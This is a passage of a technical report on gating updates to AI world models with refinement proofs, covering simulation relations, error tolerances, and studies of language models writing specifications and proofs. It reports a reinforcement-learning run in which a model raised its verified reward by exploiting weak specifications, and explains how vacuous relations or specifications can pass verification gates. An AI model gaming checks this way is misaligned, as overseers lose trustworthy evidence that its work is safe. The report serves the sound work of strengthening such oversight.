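For the robot arm, a tester can lower the confined version's limit from $x = 4$ to $x = 3$, which lets the person come within two metres. The exact relation rejects this model, and the universal relation accepts it. The tolerant relation also accepts it, because all of the model's starting states and steps are also in the one-metre version, which passed.

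The result depends on which hazardous model is used. The table also includes the unconfined version and a model in which $x$ can fall to 3 only while the sensor is calibrating. Of the relations, only the flag-dependent map uses the calibration flag.

| Relation | $x$ can fall to 3 | $x$ can fall to 0 | $x$ can fall to 3 during calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | rejected | rejected | rejected |
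| Tolerant | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Universal | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Flag-dependent | rejected | rejected | accepted |

A tester who tried only the unconfined version, the most dangerous of the three, would conclude that the tolerant relation works. Mild hazards are better tests because the unconfined version has all the steps of the model that can fall to 3, so any relation that rejects that model also rejects the unconfined one. The flag-dependent map passes both tests without calibration, and only a hazard in the right mode exposes it.

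The tester must also check that a rejection happens for the right reason. A proof written for one model can fail on another only because some of its steps no longer fit, even if a different proof would succeed. Goldweber and colleagues had the same difficulty with their short proofs about particular cases, and recommend trying to prove the opposite statement before spending time on repairs. For a finite model, a program can settle the matter. *Building a refinement checker for Z* (2011) describes how a model checker can test a proposed relation against the conditions for forward simulation, or search for a relation that meets them. In the arm example, the tester should expect the checker to report the step from 4 to 3.

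These tests keep the submitted relation fixed. If whoever proposes an update can also choose the relation, the tester must be able to choose it too, and should submit each hazardous model with the most permissive relation available. The gate will then accept every hazardous model unless it also requires safety preservation.

A gate that rejects every hazardous model in the collection may still accept one that nobody thought to include. Some hazards can't be included at all because the models can't represent them. For example, the arm models record the distance to only one person, so no choice of steps can represent a second person approaching from behind.

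## Tolerances and long chains of updates

When an engineer stands still near the robot arm, two distance sensors will usually give slightly different readings. Two models fitted to data from different sensors, or from the same sensor in different weeks, will usually differ slightly too. A gate that requires related states to have exactly the same distance would reject almost every update from one such model to another. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, called exact relations "restrictive and not robust" for models of the physical world, and proposed relations with a stated tolerance.

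Ignoring differences between models can cause collisions. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) compares a simple model of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. A controller designed with an earlier bound on the difference, which left out the noise, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs.

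### Approximate simulation

Girard and Pappas keep the start and step obligations and relax only the requirement that related states agree on their observations. Let $\text{dist}$ measure how far apart two observations are, and let $\varepsilon \geq 0$ be the tolerance. A relation $R$ that meets the start and step obligations is an approximate simulation with precision $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall (x, d) \in R : \;\; \text{dist}(o_{\text{new}}(x), o_{\text{old}}(d)) \leq \varepsilon$$

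Every matched step ends in another related pair, so the observations stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other. By the same induction as for exact simulation, the old model can match any run of the new one with observations never more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives back the exact requirement. The tolerant relation for the arm has $\varepsilon = 1$ metre.

Once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, whoever writes an update can't loosen the relation beyond it. Girard and Pappas use the term "simulation metric" for the smallest precision that any relation achieves. It depends only on the two models and on how the developers measure distance, so nobody can lower it by writing a clever relation. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) note in *S^3* that finding the metric takes a lot of computation, but a proof with any one relation gives an upper bound on it. Someone could still set $\varepsilon$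 too high.

### The safety margin

Whether the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is too high depends on the safety margin $m$, the smallest distance between the old model's reachable observations and the unsafe set. If $\varepsilon < m$, the new model is safe, because each of its reachable observations is within $\varepsilon$ of one that the old model can reach, which is at least $m$ from the unsafe set. If $\varepsilon \geq m$, the new model may still be safe, but this argument doesn't prove it.

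The old arm model reaches distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. For the two-metre requirement, the unsafe distances are 0 and 1, so the margin is 1 and a tolerance of 1 is already too large. If the only requirement is to avoid contact, the single unsafe distance is 0, which means under a metre because the models round down. The margin is then 2, so a tolerance of 1 is acceptable.

| Tolerance in whole metres | What the proof guarantees for the new model |
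|---|---|
| 0 | At least 2 metres |
| 1 | At least 1 metre |
| 2 or more | Nothing |

With a tolerance of 2 metres, the proof is vacuous for every new model that reports distances from 0 to 5 metres. The old model can stay at 2 metres while the new distance is 4 or less, and move to 3 when the new distance is 5, so it is never more than 2 metres off and never moves more than a metre at a time. Sangeerth and colleagues note that in their setting an infinite bound on the difference between two models is always valid, so they search for the smallest bound that their data support.

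### Two accepted updates that permit contact

A tolerance below the margin protects one update, but not a series of them. Suppose the requirement is to avoid contact, and a gate accepts any new model that the model in force can follow with a tolerance of 1 metre. Three models all start between 2 and 5 metres and change by at most 1 per step. They differ only in how close the person can get:

| Model | Possible distances | Smallest tolerance against the previous model | Smallest tolerance against $M_0$ |
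|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ (original) | 2 to 5 | | |
| $M_1$ | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $M_2$ | 0 to 5 | 1 | 2 |

The original follows $M_1$ by copying its distance, except that the original stays at 2 when $M_1$ is at 1. $M_1$ follows $M_2$ the same way, except that $M_1$ stays at 1 when $M_2$ is at 0. Neither the original nor $M_1$ moves more than a metre per step, so the gate accepts both updates. The workshop now has a model in which the person can touch the arm, although the original safety proof and both refinement proofs are correct.

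In general, tolerances add. Suppose $R_1$ relates $M_1$ to $M_0$ with precision $\varepsilon_1$, and $R_2$ relates $M_2$ to $M_1$ with precision $\varepsilon_2$. Girard and Pappas combine them by going through the middle model:

$$R = \{(x_2, x_0) : \exists x_1 \text{ with } (x_2, x_1) \in R_2 \text{ and } (x_1, x_0) \in R_1\}$$

For the start obligation, each starting state of $M_2$ has a starting counterpart in $M_1$, which has one in $M_0$. For the step obligation, $M_1$ can match any step of $M_2$, and $M_0$ can match that reply. The triangle inequality then bounds the difference between the observations:

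$$\text{dist}(o_2(x_2), o_0(x_0)) \leq \text{dist}(o_2(x_2), o_1(x_1)) + \text{dist}(o_1(x_1), o_0(x_0)) \leq \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1$$

So $R$ is an approximate simulation with precision $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Repeating the argument for $n$ updates gives a precision of $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$, and the original guarantee carries over as long as this total is below the original margin. Exact refinements have precision $0$, so they can form a chain of any length.

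The sum of the tolerances is only an upper bound on how much the final model differs from the original. Suppose one update shifts every distance down by a metre and the next shifts them back up. The tolerances add up to two metres, but the final model is identical to the original.

### Comparing each update with the original

A gate can avoid the accumulation by comparing every update with $M_0$ instead of with the model in force. In the example, it still accepts $M_1$. It rejects $M_2$ because the distance in $M_0$ never gets closer to 0 than 2 metres. It also accepts the update that undoes the misreading, which a gate that added up tolerances would reject.

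Some working systems compare differently. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a robot whose planning program revises a simulated copy of the scene. The system replays the robot's latest movement in the revised copy and accepts a change to a physical parameter if the revision raises no measured error by more than that error's tolerance. In one case, the robot failed to lift a slice of bread that the simulated robot had lifted. The planner reduced the bread's modelled thickness from 20 to 12 millimetres, which reproduced the slip and cut the depth error from 201 to 11 millimetres.

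The planner sees how a revision affects the fit to earlier movements, but a worse fit to them can't block the revision. Wen and Wang acknowledge that the check is local in this sense, so a series of accepted revisions could undo what earlier ones got right. But unlike a refinement gate, the system compares the simulation with measurements of the real scene, so a bad revision is likely to show up in a later movement.

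Comparing updates with a fixed original causes a problem when the original was wrong. If people in the workshop do walk up to the arm, $M_2$ is the accurate model, and a gate that rejects it leaves the AI system relying on a false one. The developers therefore need a way to replace the original. They can stop the arm or hand over to a backup, prove the requirement from scratch for $M_2$ (probably with a more cautious controller), and then use $M_2$ as the new reference.

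D-World handles its simulated scenes similarly. When no parameter value explains the measurements, the system rebuilds the scene from camera images and discards the old parameter ranges. In one episode with a towel, a rebuild took about 20 minutes, compared with 3 to 6 minutes for a round of planning. When rebuilds take this long, developers will be tempted to put them off and patch the existing model again.

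Comparing updates with a fixed original can also block corrections that make the model safer. Suppose a new barrier keeps people between 3 and 8 metres from the arm. A distance of 8 metres differs by at least 3 metres from every distance in the original, so the update needs a tolerance of 3 and fails. The developers could count only differences that bring the person closer, by replacing the absolute difference with $\max(0, o_{\text{old}}(d) - o_{\text{new}}(x))$. The barrier update then has a difference of 0. This one-sided measure also satisfies the triangle inequality, so tolerances still add. However, it only works if the developers know which direction is dangerous.

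### Recomputing the margin after each update

The gate can also keep comparing each update with the model in force, provided it tracks the remaining margin. One way that takes little computation is to subtract each update's tolerance from the margin. The original model has a margin of 2 metres from contact and $M_1$ uses up 1 metre. The remaining 1 metre is not greater than the tolerance that $M_2$ needs, so the gate rejects $M_2$.

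Alternatively, the developers can compute the margin directly from the new model's reachable states. This can recover margin that subtraction removed, for example after the misread sensor position has been corrected. However, it amounts to verifying the new model from scratch.

Neither method keeps people at a comfortable distance if the only rule is that each tolerance must be smaller than the current margin. Suppose distance is continuous and every update uses up half of the remaining margin. Ten updates then reduce a margin of 2 metres to about 2 millimetres. Contact is still impossible in the model, and every update has obeyed the rule. If the developers want to keep a metre in reserve, they have to include it in the requirement.

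With a learned model, the margin can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) trained a world model and a safety measure for a simulated robot arm on 3,000 recorded runs, of which 1,286 had ended in failure. Ordinary errors in the world model put the boundary of the unsafe set in the wrong place. The paper corrects for this by adjusting the safety measure during operation according to how far off the model's predictions have been.

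### Error bounds for learned models

The tolerance in an approximate simulation holds for a whole run. Many results about learned models bound the error of a single step instead, and that error can grow as the run goes on. A lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) makes this precise for models with probabilities. Suppose that, at each step, the probabilities that the learned and the real system assign to any event differ by at most $\varepsilon$. After $H$ steps they differ by at most

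$$\min\{1, H\varepsilon\}$$

Once $H\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the bound gives no information, because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1.

The bound weakens as updates accumulate. If each of $k$ updates changes the one-step probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$, the latest model differs from the original by at most $k\varepsilon$ per step, and the bound becomes $\min\{1, kH\varepsilon\}$. For runs of $H = 100$ steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a single update can change the probability of ending in an unsafe state by at most 1 percentage point. After 100 updates, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits the change.

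Feedback can stop errors from building up within a run. For the TurtleBot, Sangeerth and colleagues bounded the one-step difference between the model and the simulator's average behaviour at about 0.112 along each axis, on a floor 4 units wide. The model moves at most 0.01 per step, so the bound is loose. If the errors added up, they could exceed the width of the floor after 36 steps, or about a third of a second. The researchers designed a controller that tolerates an error of this size at every step, and none of its 1,000 simulated runs hit an obstacle. The formal guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it covers only the average path and holds with a probability of 95.95%.

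The 95.95% confidence is what remains after subtracting the chances that the bound is wrong for each of the model's three variables, which total 4.05%. These chances also add up over a chain of updates. If a gate accepted each update at 95.95% confidence, the total would exceed 100% after 25 updates. The simulation relation in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) has a similar limit. It connects an unknown system to a finite model built on a learned, compressed representation. Safety carries over from the model to the system with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the $\delta$ for each update must be counted when there are several.

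The errors shrink slowly as data are added. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates a finite model from $n$ observations of a system with $d$ state variables, and proves that the error in the model's transition probabilities eventually shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/(3+d)}$. At that rate, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data with two state variables and about 512 times as much with six.

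Developers can avoid tolerances by making the coarser model permissive enough to include every error. Peper and colleagues divide a continuous state space into cells and bound the states reachable from each cell in one step. They then allow a step to every cell that the bound touches. This gives an exact forward simulation, with the inaccuracy appearing as extra behaviour in the coarse model. For world models, developers would start with an original that allows more behaviour than they expect. Updates that stay within it lose no margin, however many there are, but a more permissive original is harder to prove safe.

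### Recalibration in foundation world models

Delgrange proposes to make this kind of accounting part of learning "foundation world models", which are persistent models that an agent reuses across tasks. The agent would keep estimating how far its model is from the real environment, and the verifier would use that estimate to limit how far ahead it relies on the model's predictions. In the warehouse example, if traffic changes and the safety margin drops below a threshold, the verifier could reject risky updates and send the robot to collect more data. The proposal is a research agenda from a conference track for speculative ideas and includes no experiments.

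Part of the agenda builds on safe policy improvement, a method that accepts a change to the agent's behaviour only if the new behaviour provably does no worse than a baseline under every model consistent with the data. The baseline serves a similar purpose to the fixed original. Delgrange notes that existing versions of the method need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

The agenda also lets the specification change. When something blocks a corridor, a language model would revise the robot's task specification, write a new world model as a program and submit it to the verifier. Delgrange warns that drift in the abstraction or the specification can amplify errors. With the arm, for example, $M_1$ fails the two-metre requirement. If someone changes the requirement to "no contact", the original's margin rises from 1 metre to 2 and $M_1$ passes, even though nothing in the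 workshop has moved. A gate that measures drift against a margin therefore has to keep the unsafe set fixed, or treat any change to it as a separate decision.

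## What happens when AI writes the relation

Writing an abstraction relation takes expertise, so developers who often update a world model would probably like a language model to do it. The same language model could write the new world model and the proof, and revise all three until the checker accepts them. Moon and Varshney (2026) tried something close to this in *Containment Verification*. They had language models write an abstract specification, the abstraction relations and a refinement proof for PocketFlow, a small software framework for building AI agents. The models wrote these in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

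The proof has the same structure as one for a world-model update would have, with the abstract specification in place of the old model and a detailed model of the framework in place of the new one. But the abstract specification was new, whereas a refinement gate starts from an old model that someone has already proved safe.

### Safety preservation in the PocketFlow proof

A PocketFlow program, called a Flow, is a graph of steps. A central loop carries out the actions the AI chooses. The safety policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace and call only tools on an approved list, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take.

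Moon and Varshney's definition of refinement has three conditions. The first two are the start and step obligations, except that each step also produces an event, such as reading a file, and matched steps must produce related events. The third is a safety-preservation clause, which applies to every matched pair of steps:

$$P_{\text{abstract}}(t) \Rightarrow P_{\text{detailed}}(u)$$

Here $u$ is a step of the detailed model and $t$ is the matching abstract step. Each policy $P$ applies to a whole step, which consists of the state before, the AI's action, the event and the state after. If the abstract step complies with the abstract policy, the detailed step must comply with the detailed policy. A universal relation would match every detailed step with some permitted abstract step, so the clause would fail if any detailed step broke the detailed policy.

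Even with this clause, Moon and Varshney list the relations in the trusted base, along with the detailed policy, the Dafny tools and the assumption that every real effect passes through the modelled interface. Strictly, their theorem doesn't require trusting the relations. Its conclusion is that the detailed policy always holds. That conclusion doesn't involve the relations, so a bad relation can't make it false once Dafny has checked all three conditions. The relations still matter to anyone who reads the abstract specification to learn what the system guarantees, because they determine what the specification's terms refer to.

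### The information barrier and the three gates

A language model that sees a program while writing its specification may simply describe what the program does. The program will then meet its specification, but the proof won't show that the program is safe. Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this with an information barrier. The step that derives the safety property receives a description of the interface and a fixed template of properties, but not the implementation. The pipeline then locks the property, so a later step that builds the detailed model with the implementation in view can't weaken it.

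By construction, the property carries no information about the implementation beyond what the interface, the template and the language model's weights already contain. The weights matter because PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so the language model could have learned about its code in training.

Before the final verification, each specification has to pass three gates:

1. **Resolution.** The Dafny text must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
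2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline guts the proof by reducing its invariant to the condition that states are well formed and by emptying the lemmas. The gutted proof must fail.
3. **Discrimination.** A language model introduces a plausible modelling error into the proof. This version must fail too.

The second and third gates adapt vacuity detection and mutation testing to refinement. They change only the file that contains the abstraction and the proof, and leave the main theorem unchanged. A failure at the second gate is ambiguous, for much the same reason as with damaged relations for the robot arm. The gate removes the invariant's content and the proof's hints together, so the proof may fail only because Dafny can't find the argument without the hints.

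Moon and Varshney tested two Flows with and without the barrier, four runs in all. One was an agent that reads files, and the other was an agent that looks up documents before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal text. In every run, every path passed all three gates, and Dafny verified every final proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path.

### A safety property about an empty list

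For the file-reading agent, the template had the right fields, and the barrier made little difference. The specification written without the barrier wasn't tautological, although it contained traces of the implementation, such as an extra condition on the agent's history and comments that quoted lines of source code.

The template didn't fit the second Flow. That Flow records which documents the agent has read, and the agent may read only documents on a permitted list. The template has no fields for documents. Its closest fields are a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools.

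| | With the barrier | Without the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent reads a document | The specification adds an entry to the list of tool calls | The specification leaves the list of tool calls unchanged |
| "Every tool call is on the approved list" | Means that every document read is on the permitted list | True because the list of tool calls is always empty |
| Three gates | Passed | Passed |

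Without the barrier, the language model had information that distinguished documents from tool calls, and it never filled in the tool-call field. The safety property then held vacuously, because the list stayed empty however many forbidden documents the agent read. Similarly, the constant map keeps the old distance at 2 even when the person walks right up to the robot arm.

The safety-preservation clause rejects the constant map, but it doesn't help here. The detailed policy is also about tool calls, so the clause only connects one statement about an empty list to another. The definition of "safe" is wrong, and no proof about the relation can correct it.

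The gates missed the problem because they test a different part of the proof. The invariant that the second gate removes concerns the step count, the stopping condition and the agent's history. Removing it breaks the proof whether or not anything ever enters the list of tool calls.

With the barrier, the language model had to describe the Flow in the template's vocabulary, so it produced a property with some content. However, the renaming means a reviewer has to know that "tool call" now means "document read".

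### How far four runs generalise

One clear case shows that all three gates can pass a vacuous safety property, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Only two runs used the barrier, and a barrier that failed half the time would still produce two clean runs one time in four. All four runs also used the same template, language models and framework, which has only four kinds of action.

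In a world-model update the old model is fixed, so an AI system can't rewrite it to leave a variable unused. The system can get the same effect through the relation, for example by assigning "2 metres" to every floor tile in the ceiling-camera model. The PocketFlow failure arose where the two vocabularies didn't match, and a new kind of sensor produces the same mismatch.

Moon and Varshney propose a "template-fitness" check, run before the final verification, that each part of the safety property applies to something in at least one reachable state. The check would have caught this failure because, for the second Flow, it would require some reachable state to have a non-empty list of tool calls. It would still accept a specification that recorded the first document and ignored all later ones. Moon and Varshney also suggest generating a new template for each Flow from its interface description,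 behind the same barrier, so that the template has the right fields.

### AI-written gluing invariants

In Event-B, the abstraction relation is called the gluing invariant. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes it automatically. The language model GPT-5 reads requirements in ordinary language and plans a series of increasingly detailed models and the gluing invariants that connect them. It then writes the models and repairs them when proofs fail.

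The system runs a model checker on each gluing invariant to search for counterexamples and contradictions, and then automatic provers attempt the proofs that involve the invariant. These checks can find an invariant that is false or contradictory, but they don't test whether it is too permissive. For example, the invariant "true" has no counterexamples and contradicts nothing. Proofs of Event-B's other refinement obligations could still fail with it, because they often need information that "true" doesn't provide.

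Event-B Agent proved 97.9% of all proof obligations and 92.6% of those specific to refinement across 27 systems, which averaged 182 obligations each. On the nine most complex systems, it proved 82.1% of the refinement obligations. These figures measure how many proofs succeeded, so they don't show how often the gluing invariants were weak.

Repairs matter as much as first attempts. Of the repair operations that helped complete a proof, 38% changed the model, 34% changed the proof, 19% changed both, and the rest only gathered information. Many changes to the model are legitimate corrections. In one example, the agent strengthened an event's guard so that the event could occur only when a counter was at least 1. This was harmless because the algorithm never lets the counter reach 0. In a world model, the same kind of repair could remove something that people really do, such as stepping closer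 to the arm.

Another repair rule lets the system add an axiom. Suppose a proof needs $x = y$, where the two values come from models at different levels of detail, and the system has established only that $f(x) = f(y)$. The rule suggests adding the axiom that $f(x) = f(y)$ implies $x = y$, "if suitable". The robot arm's halving function gives 2 for both 4 and 5, so the axiom would imply that $4 = 5$. Wang and colleagues also use ProB, which checks axioms for consistency and would probably catch such an obvious contradiction. But an axiom can be consistent and still be false in the workshop, and the provers would then use it as if it were true.

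One of the comparison systems had to model a search for the smallest value of a function. The model checker accepted its model even though it worked only if that value was 3, which is a good example of a proof about the wrong thing.

### How often AI-written specifications are weak

There is much more evidence about specifications for ordinary programs. These consist mainly of preconditions, which restrict a program's inputs, and postconditions, which restrict its results. Such specifications differ from abstraction relations but can be too weak in a similar way.

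*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turned programming-contest problems into 2,751 verified Dafny programs. The paper reports that the specifications were often too weak, particularly the postconditions, and that repeated rounds of error correction weakened them further. It gives no overall rate. In one example, a program that should recognise arithmetic progressions had no postcondition.

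Their remedy is to write the specification first, test it on known inputs and outputs, and then freeze it. A good specification should accept the correct output and reject altered ones, such as a number that is off by one. When a language model later writes the program, it must keep the preconditions exactly and may only add postconditions. That rule wouldn't work for an abstraction relation, where an added condition can make the proof easier.

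*Spec-Harness* collects 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools produced the rest. No postcondition was present in 22.7%, and about another 5.6% came with code that the language model had changed, usually in the body of the program. Only 35.6% held on at least three quarters of the valid test cases and also rejected at least three quarters of the wrong outputs. This measure is rough, as it matched two people's ratings on 67 of 100 specifications.

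The same paper introduces VeriAct, an agent that can consult these strength scores while it writes. On a benchmark of 120 Java methods, the scores raised the share of adequate specifications from 57% to 63%, and on a second set of 120 from 25% to 28%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, improved more, from 60% to 75% and from 25% to 41%. Stronger specifications are harder to prove, and VeriAct's verification rate on the second set fell from 87% to 68%, so a gate that counted only accepted proofs would have recorded a decline.

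The lowest rates of meaningful specifications come from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced an existing method for generating verified programs in Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7, and examined what the accepted proofs were about:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
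| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The table is better evidence about the acceptance rate than about how often the language model failed. The acceptance rate stayed above 92% even though most proofs established nothing about the program's results. The figures don't mean that the model failed 98% of the time, because the method's example prompts contained no postconditions and the model followed the format it was given. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

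Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline that rejects any program without such a reference. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. As in the PocketFlow study, some specifications passed a check of their form but had errors in their meaning.

Testing can reduce the rate considerably. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* used test cases to expose weak postconditions during generation, then compared the resulting specifications for 110 programs with ones written by experts. Only four still had problems, three with preconditions that were too weak and one with a postcondition that was too strong. But programs like these have known correct outputs. For a world model, the equivalent would be workshop situations that people have already classified as safe or unsafe.

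### Whether seeing the program misleads the author

The PocketFlow barrier is based on the idea that an author who sees the implementation may copy its mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs, of which 903 were wrong. They gave three language models a requirement in ordinary language and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked them to write a formal specification.

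For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make verification fail. When verification passed, the researchers called the specification "misled" if it described the program's mistaken behaviour and "weak" if it was too loose to expose the mistake:

| Language model | Well-formed specifications of wrong programs | Misled | Weak | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 48 | 35 | 17% |
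| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 27 | 6 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 36 | 33 | 13% |

All three models were misled more often than they were merely vague. A failed verification didn't prove that the specification was good either, because only about a quarter of the wrong programs received one that was both well formed and faithful to the requirement.

The researchers then asked the models to reason about the requirement alone before seeing the program. On wrong programs, this raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. The models could still depart from what they had first written once they saw the program, so this was a weaker safeguard than Moon and Varshney's locked property.

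Hiding the program completely also reduces how many specifications pass verification. On correct programs, 18.5% of the specifications passed when the models were given both the requirement and the program, and 9.3% passed when they were given only the requirement and the function's signature. A specification for a proof has to include technical details, such as loop invariants, that depend on the code. Moon and Varshney avoid this problem by hiding the implementation only from the step that derives the safety property. For a world-model update, the equivalent would be to define "safe" for the new model without seeing the proposed relation, and then to write the relation with access to everything.

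### Errors and optimisation against the checker

All of these results can occur without a language model trying to get past the checker. The empty list of tool calls came from a template that didn't fit, and the missing postconditions in Vempaty and colleagues' study came largely from the prompt. Weak specifications can also accumulate because a procedure keeps whatever the checker accepts. *Spec-Harness* found this with Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model. Houdini generates many candidate conditions and deletes those the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions remain. Among Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

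Training can teach a model to exploit such a weakness. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the specifications came with the tasks, and the model wrote only the programs and proofs. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, partly because the model learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. A new training run without the vulnerable tasks raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A fixed definition of "safe" would therefore not protect a gate if the definition were weak and developers trained an AI system on the gate's verdicts.

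Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make specifications weaker, though. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used it to train language models to write the Dafny specifications themselves, with automatic feedback from the verifier. A growing share of the verified specifications were stronger than the reference ones.

Other reports suggest that training caused the problem but don't establish it. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset in which many tasks had tautological preconditions and postconditions. It calls these signs of reward hacking, but we can't tell exploitation from ordinary error by looking only at the finished tasks. *ExVerus* kept 67 tasks after a language model had judged each one five times. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for postconditions that are always true or preconditions that are always false, because a model might otherwise learn to prefer them to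 meaningful attempts that fail. This is a precaution, and the paper doesn't measure how often models would do so.

A simple defence against both errors and exploitation is to restrict what the AI system may change. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses a language model to fill gaps in proofs that a compiler's changes to a program are correct refinements. The model's instructions forbid it to alter the theorem or the definitions of the two programs.

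AI agents had more freedom in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), where they wrote most of the proof scripts for a processor design. They could change the proof's invariants freely, because the final theorem didn't depend on them, but they needed human approval to change the agreed design or specification. An abstraction relation can be treated like the invariants if the two models share a fixed observation. But if the relation also determines what "two metres" means in the new model, changing it changes the specification.

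## Who should write and approve the relation

Suppose everyone in the workshop has signed a specification that requires at least two metres between people and the robot arm. When a ceiling camera replaces the distance sensor, somebody has to decide which floor tiles count as two metres away. If they label a tile "2 metres" when it is 1.5 metres from the arm, the arm may run while a person stands there. Comparing the old and new versions of the specification would not reveal the mistake, because the specification hasn't changed.

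The same can happen with a more elaborate specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of a research programme at the UK government funding agency ARIA, includes an example specification. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Modellers can define the formula's term "Harmed" in the same language as the world model. An update that narrowed this definition, or left some people out of the model, would lower the calculated probability without changing the formula.

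Whoever writes the relation also has some power over the specification. Developers could give that power to the update's proposer, an independent author, the people who own the safety labels, or reviewers who approve every change.

### The proposer writes the relation

The proposer knows the new model best and can supply the relation and the proof together. If the gate requires updates to preserve safety, and the proposer can't edit the definition of "safe", a bad relation can't get an unsafe model accepted. Some tools already restrict such edits. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an AI agent translates a program into Dafny and searches for a proof, while checks on the text prevent it from simplifying or altering the task partway through.

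A fixed definition protects only what it mentions, which is its main weakness. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a relation for a messaging system that requires the two models to have the same messages in their queues but ignores other variables, such as locks and counters. This is enough to carry over a limit on queue length, but a secure and an insecure version of the "send" function both refine the same abstract specification under this relation. A proposer with the insecure version would have no reason to write a stricter relation.

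### An independent author

An independent author has less reason to want the update to pass, and can write down what the states mean before seeing the proof. *CertiFlash* (2026), a framework for verifying the software that manages solid-state drives, shows the benefit of separating the specification from the proof. Its proofs use an invariant with 27 main clauses, which the developers derived from earlier designs and their known failures. They wrote the specification, an idealised storage device, independently of those clauses, so a gap in the invariant doesn't weaken the standard the software has to meet.

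But independent authors often disagree. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one language model turned the eligibility criteria of clinical trials into a Dafny predicate. A second wrote a program from the same text without seeing the predicate's thresholds, and Dafny checked whether the program matched the predicate. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, they matched for 54 of 91 documents (59.3%). In 24 of the others, the two had contradictory thresholds, and in the remaining 13, one missed criteria that the other included. With a newer pair of models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, the match rate was only 34.4%.

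These figures probably overstate the problem, because Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the clinicians intended. Somebody would still have to settle each disagreement, which could take a lot of time, although ambiguous text is what a person should be reviewing.

Independence is also easy to lose. In an earlier version of the experiment, Maji gave both models the same list of extracted facts, and their outputs agreed at the first attempt on 50 of 52 documents because the shared list left little room for them to differ. In a later run, one program passed only because it called the other model's predicate instead of computing the answer itself. An independent author who starts from the proposer's notes on what each tile means could likewise copy the proposer's mistake.

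### Labels that stakeholders own

When both models are finite, a program can compute the largest relation that respects fixed labels, so nobody needs to write one. People still have to provide the labels, and those who work near the arm could be responsible for them. Dalrymple planned something similar for specifications, where groups of stakeholders would discuss acceptable risks and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. Labels suit such groups better than relations do, because a worker who knows no logic can still say whether the arm should be allowed to move while someone stands on a particular tile.

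Someone has to extend the labels to the new model's states. The workers could label a few hundred tiles by standing on each one. But if the model also records the arm's angle and speed, it may have millions of states, and the workers would have to give a general rule instead. An engineer would then translate that rule into the model's variables, and could make the same mistakes as someone writing a relation.

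### People review every change

Dalrymple's thesis includes a diagram of the planned workflow. AI models propose changes to the safety specifications after discussions with stakeholders, and to the world models on the basis of scientific papers, data and conversations with experts. All changes go into a version control system, which records who changed what, "with human auditing and code review of all patches". Dalrymple says teams of people must audit the world models because the guarantee treats them as the truth about what might happen.

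Human review can find errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of translating program descriptions into formal specifications, reports a review of 300 reference problems. The test set turned out to contain 14 specification errors:

| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| A proof attempt only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the review caught, two formal versions of the specification had already been proved to agree, but both were wrong in the same way. The two errors in the last row had passed the review, so proof attempts are worth keeping too.

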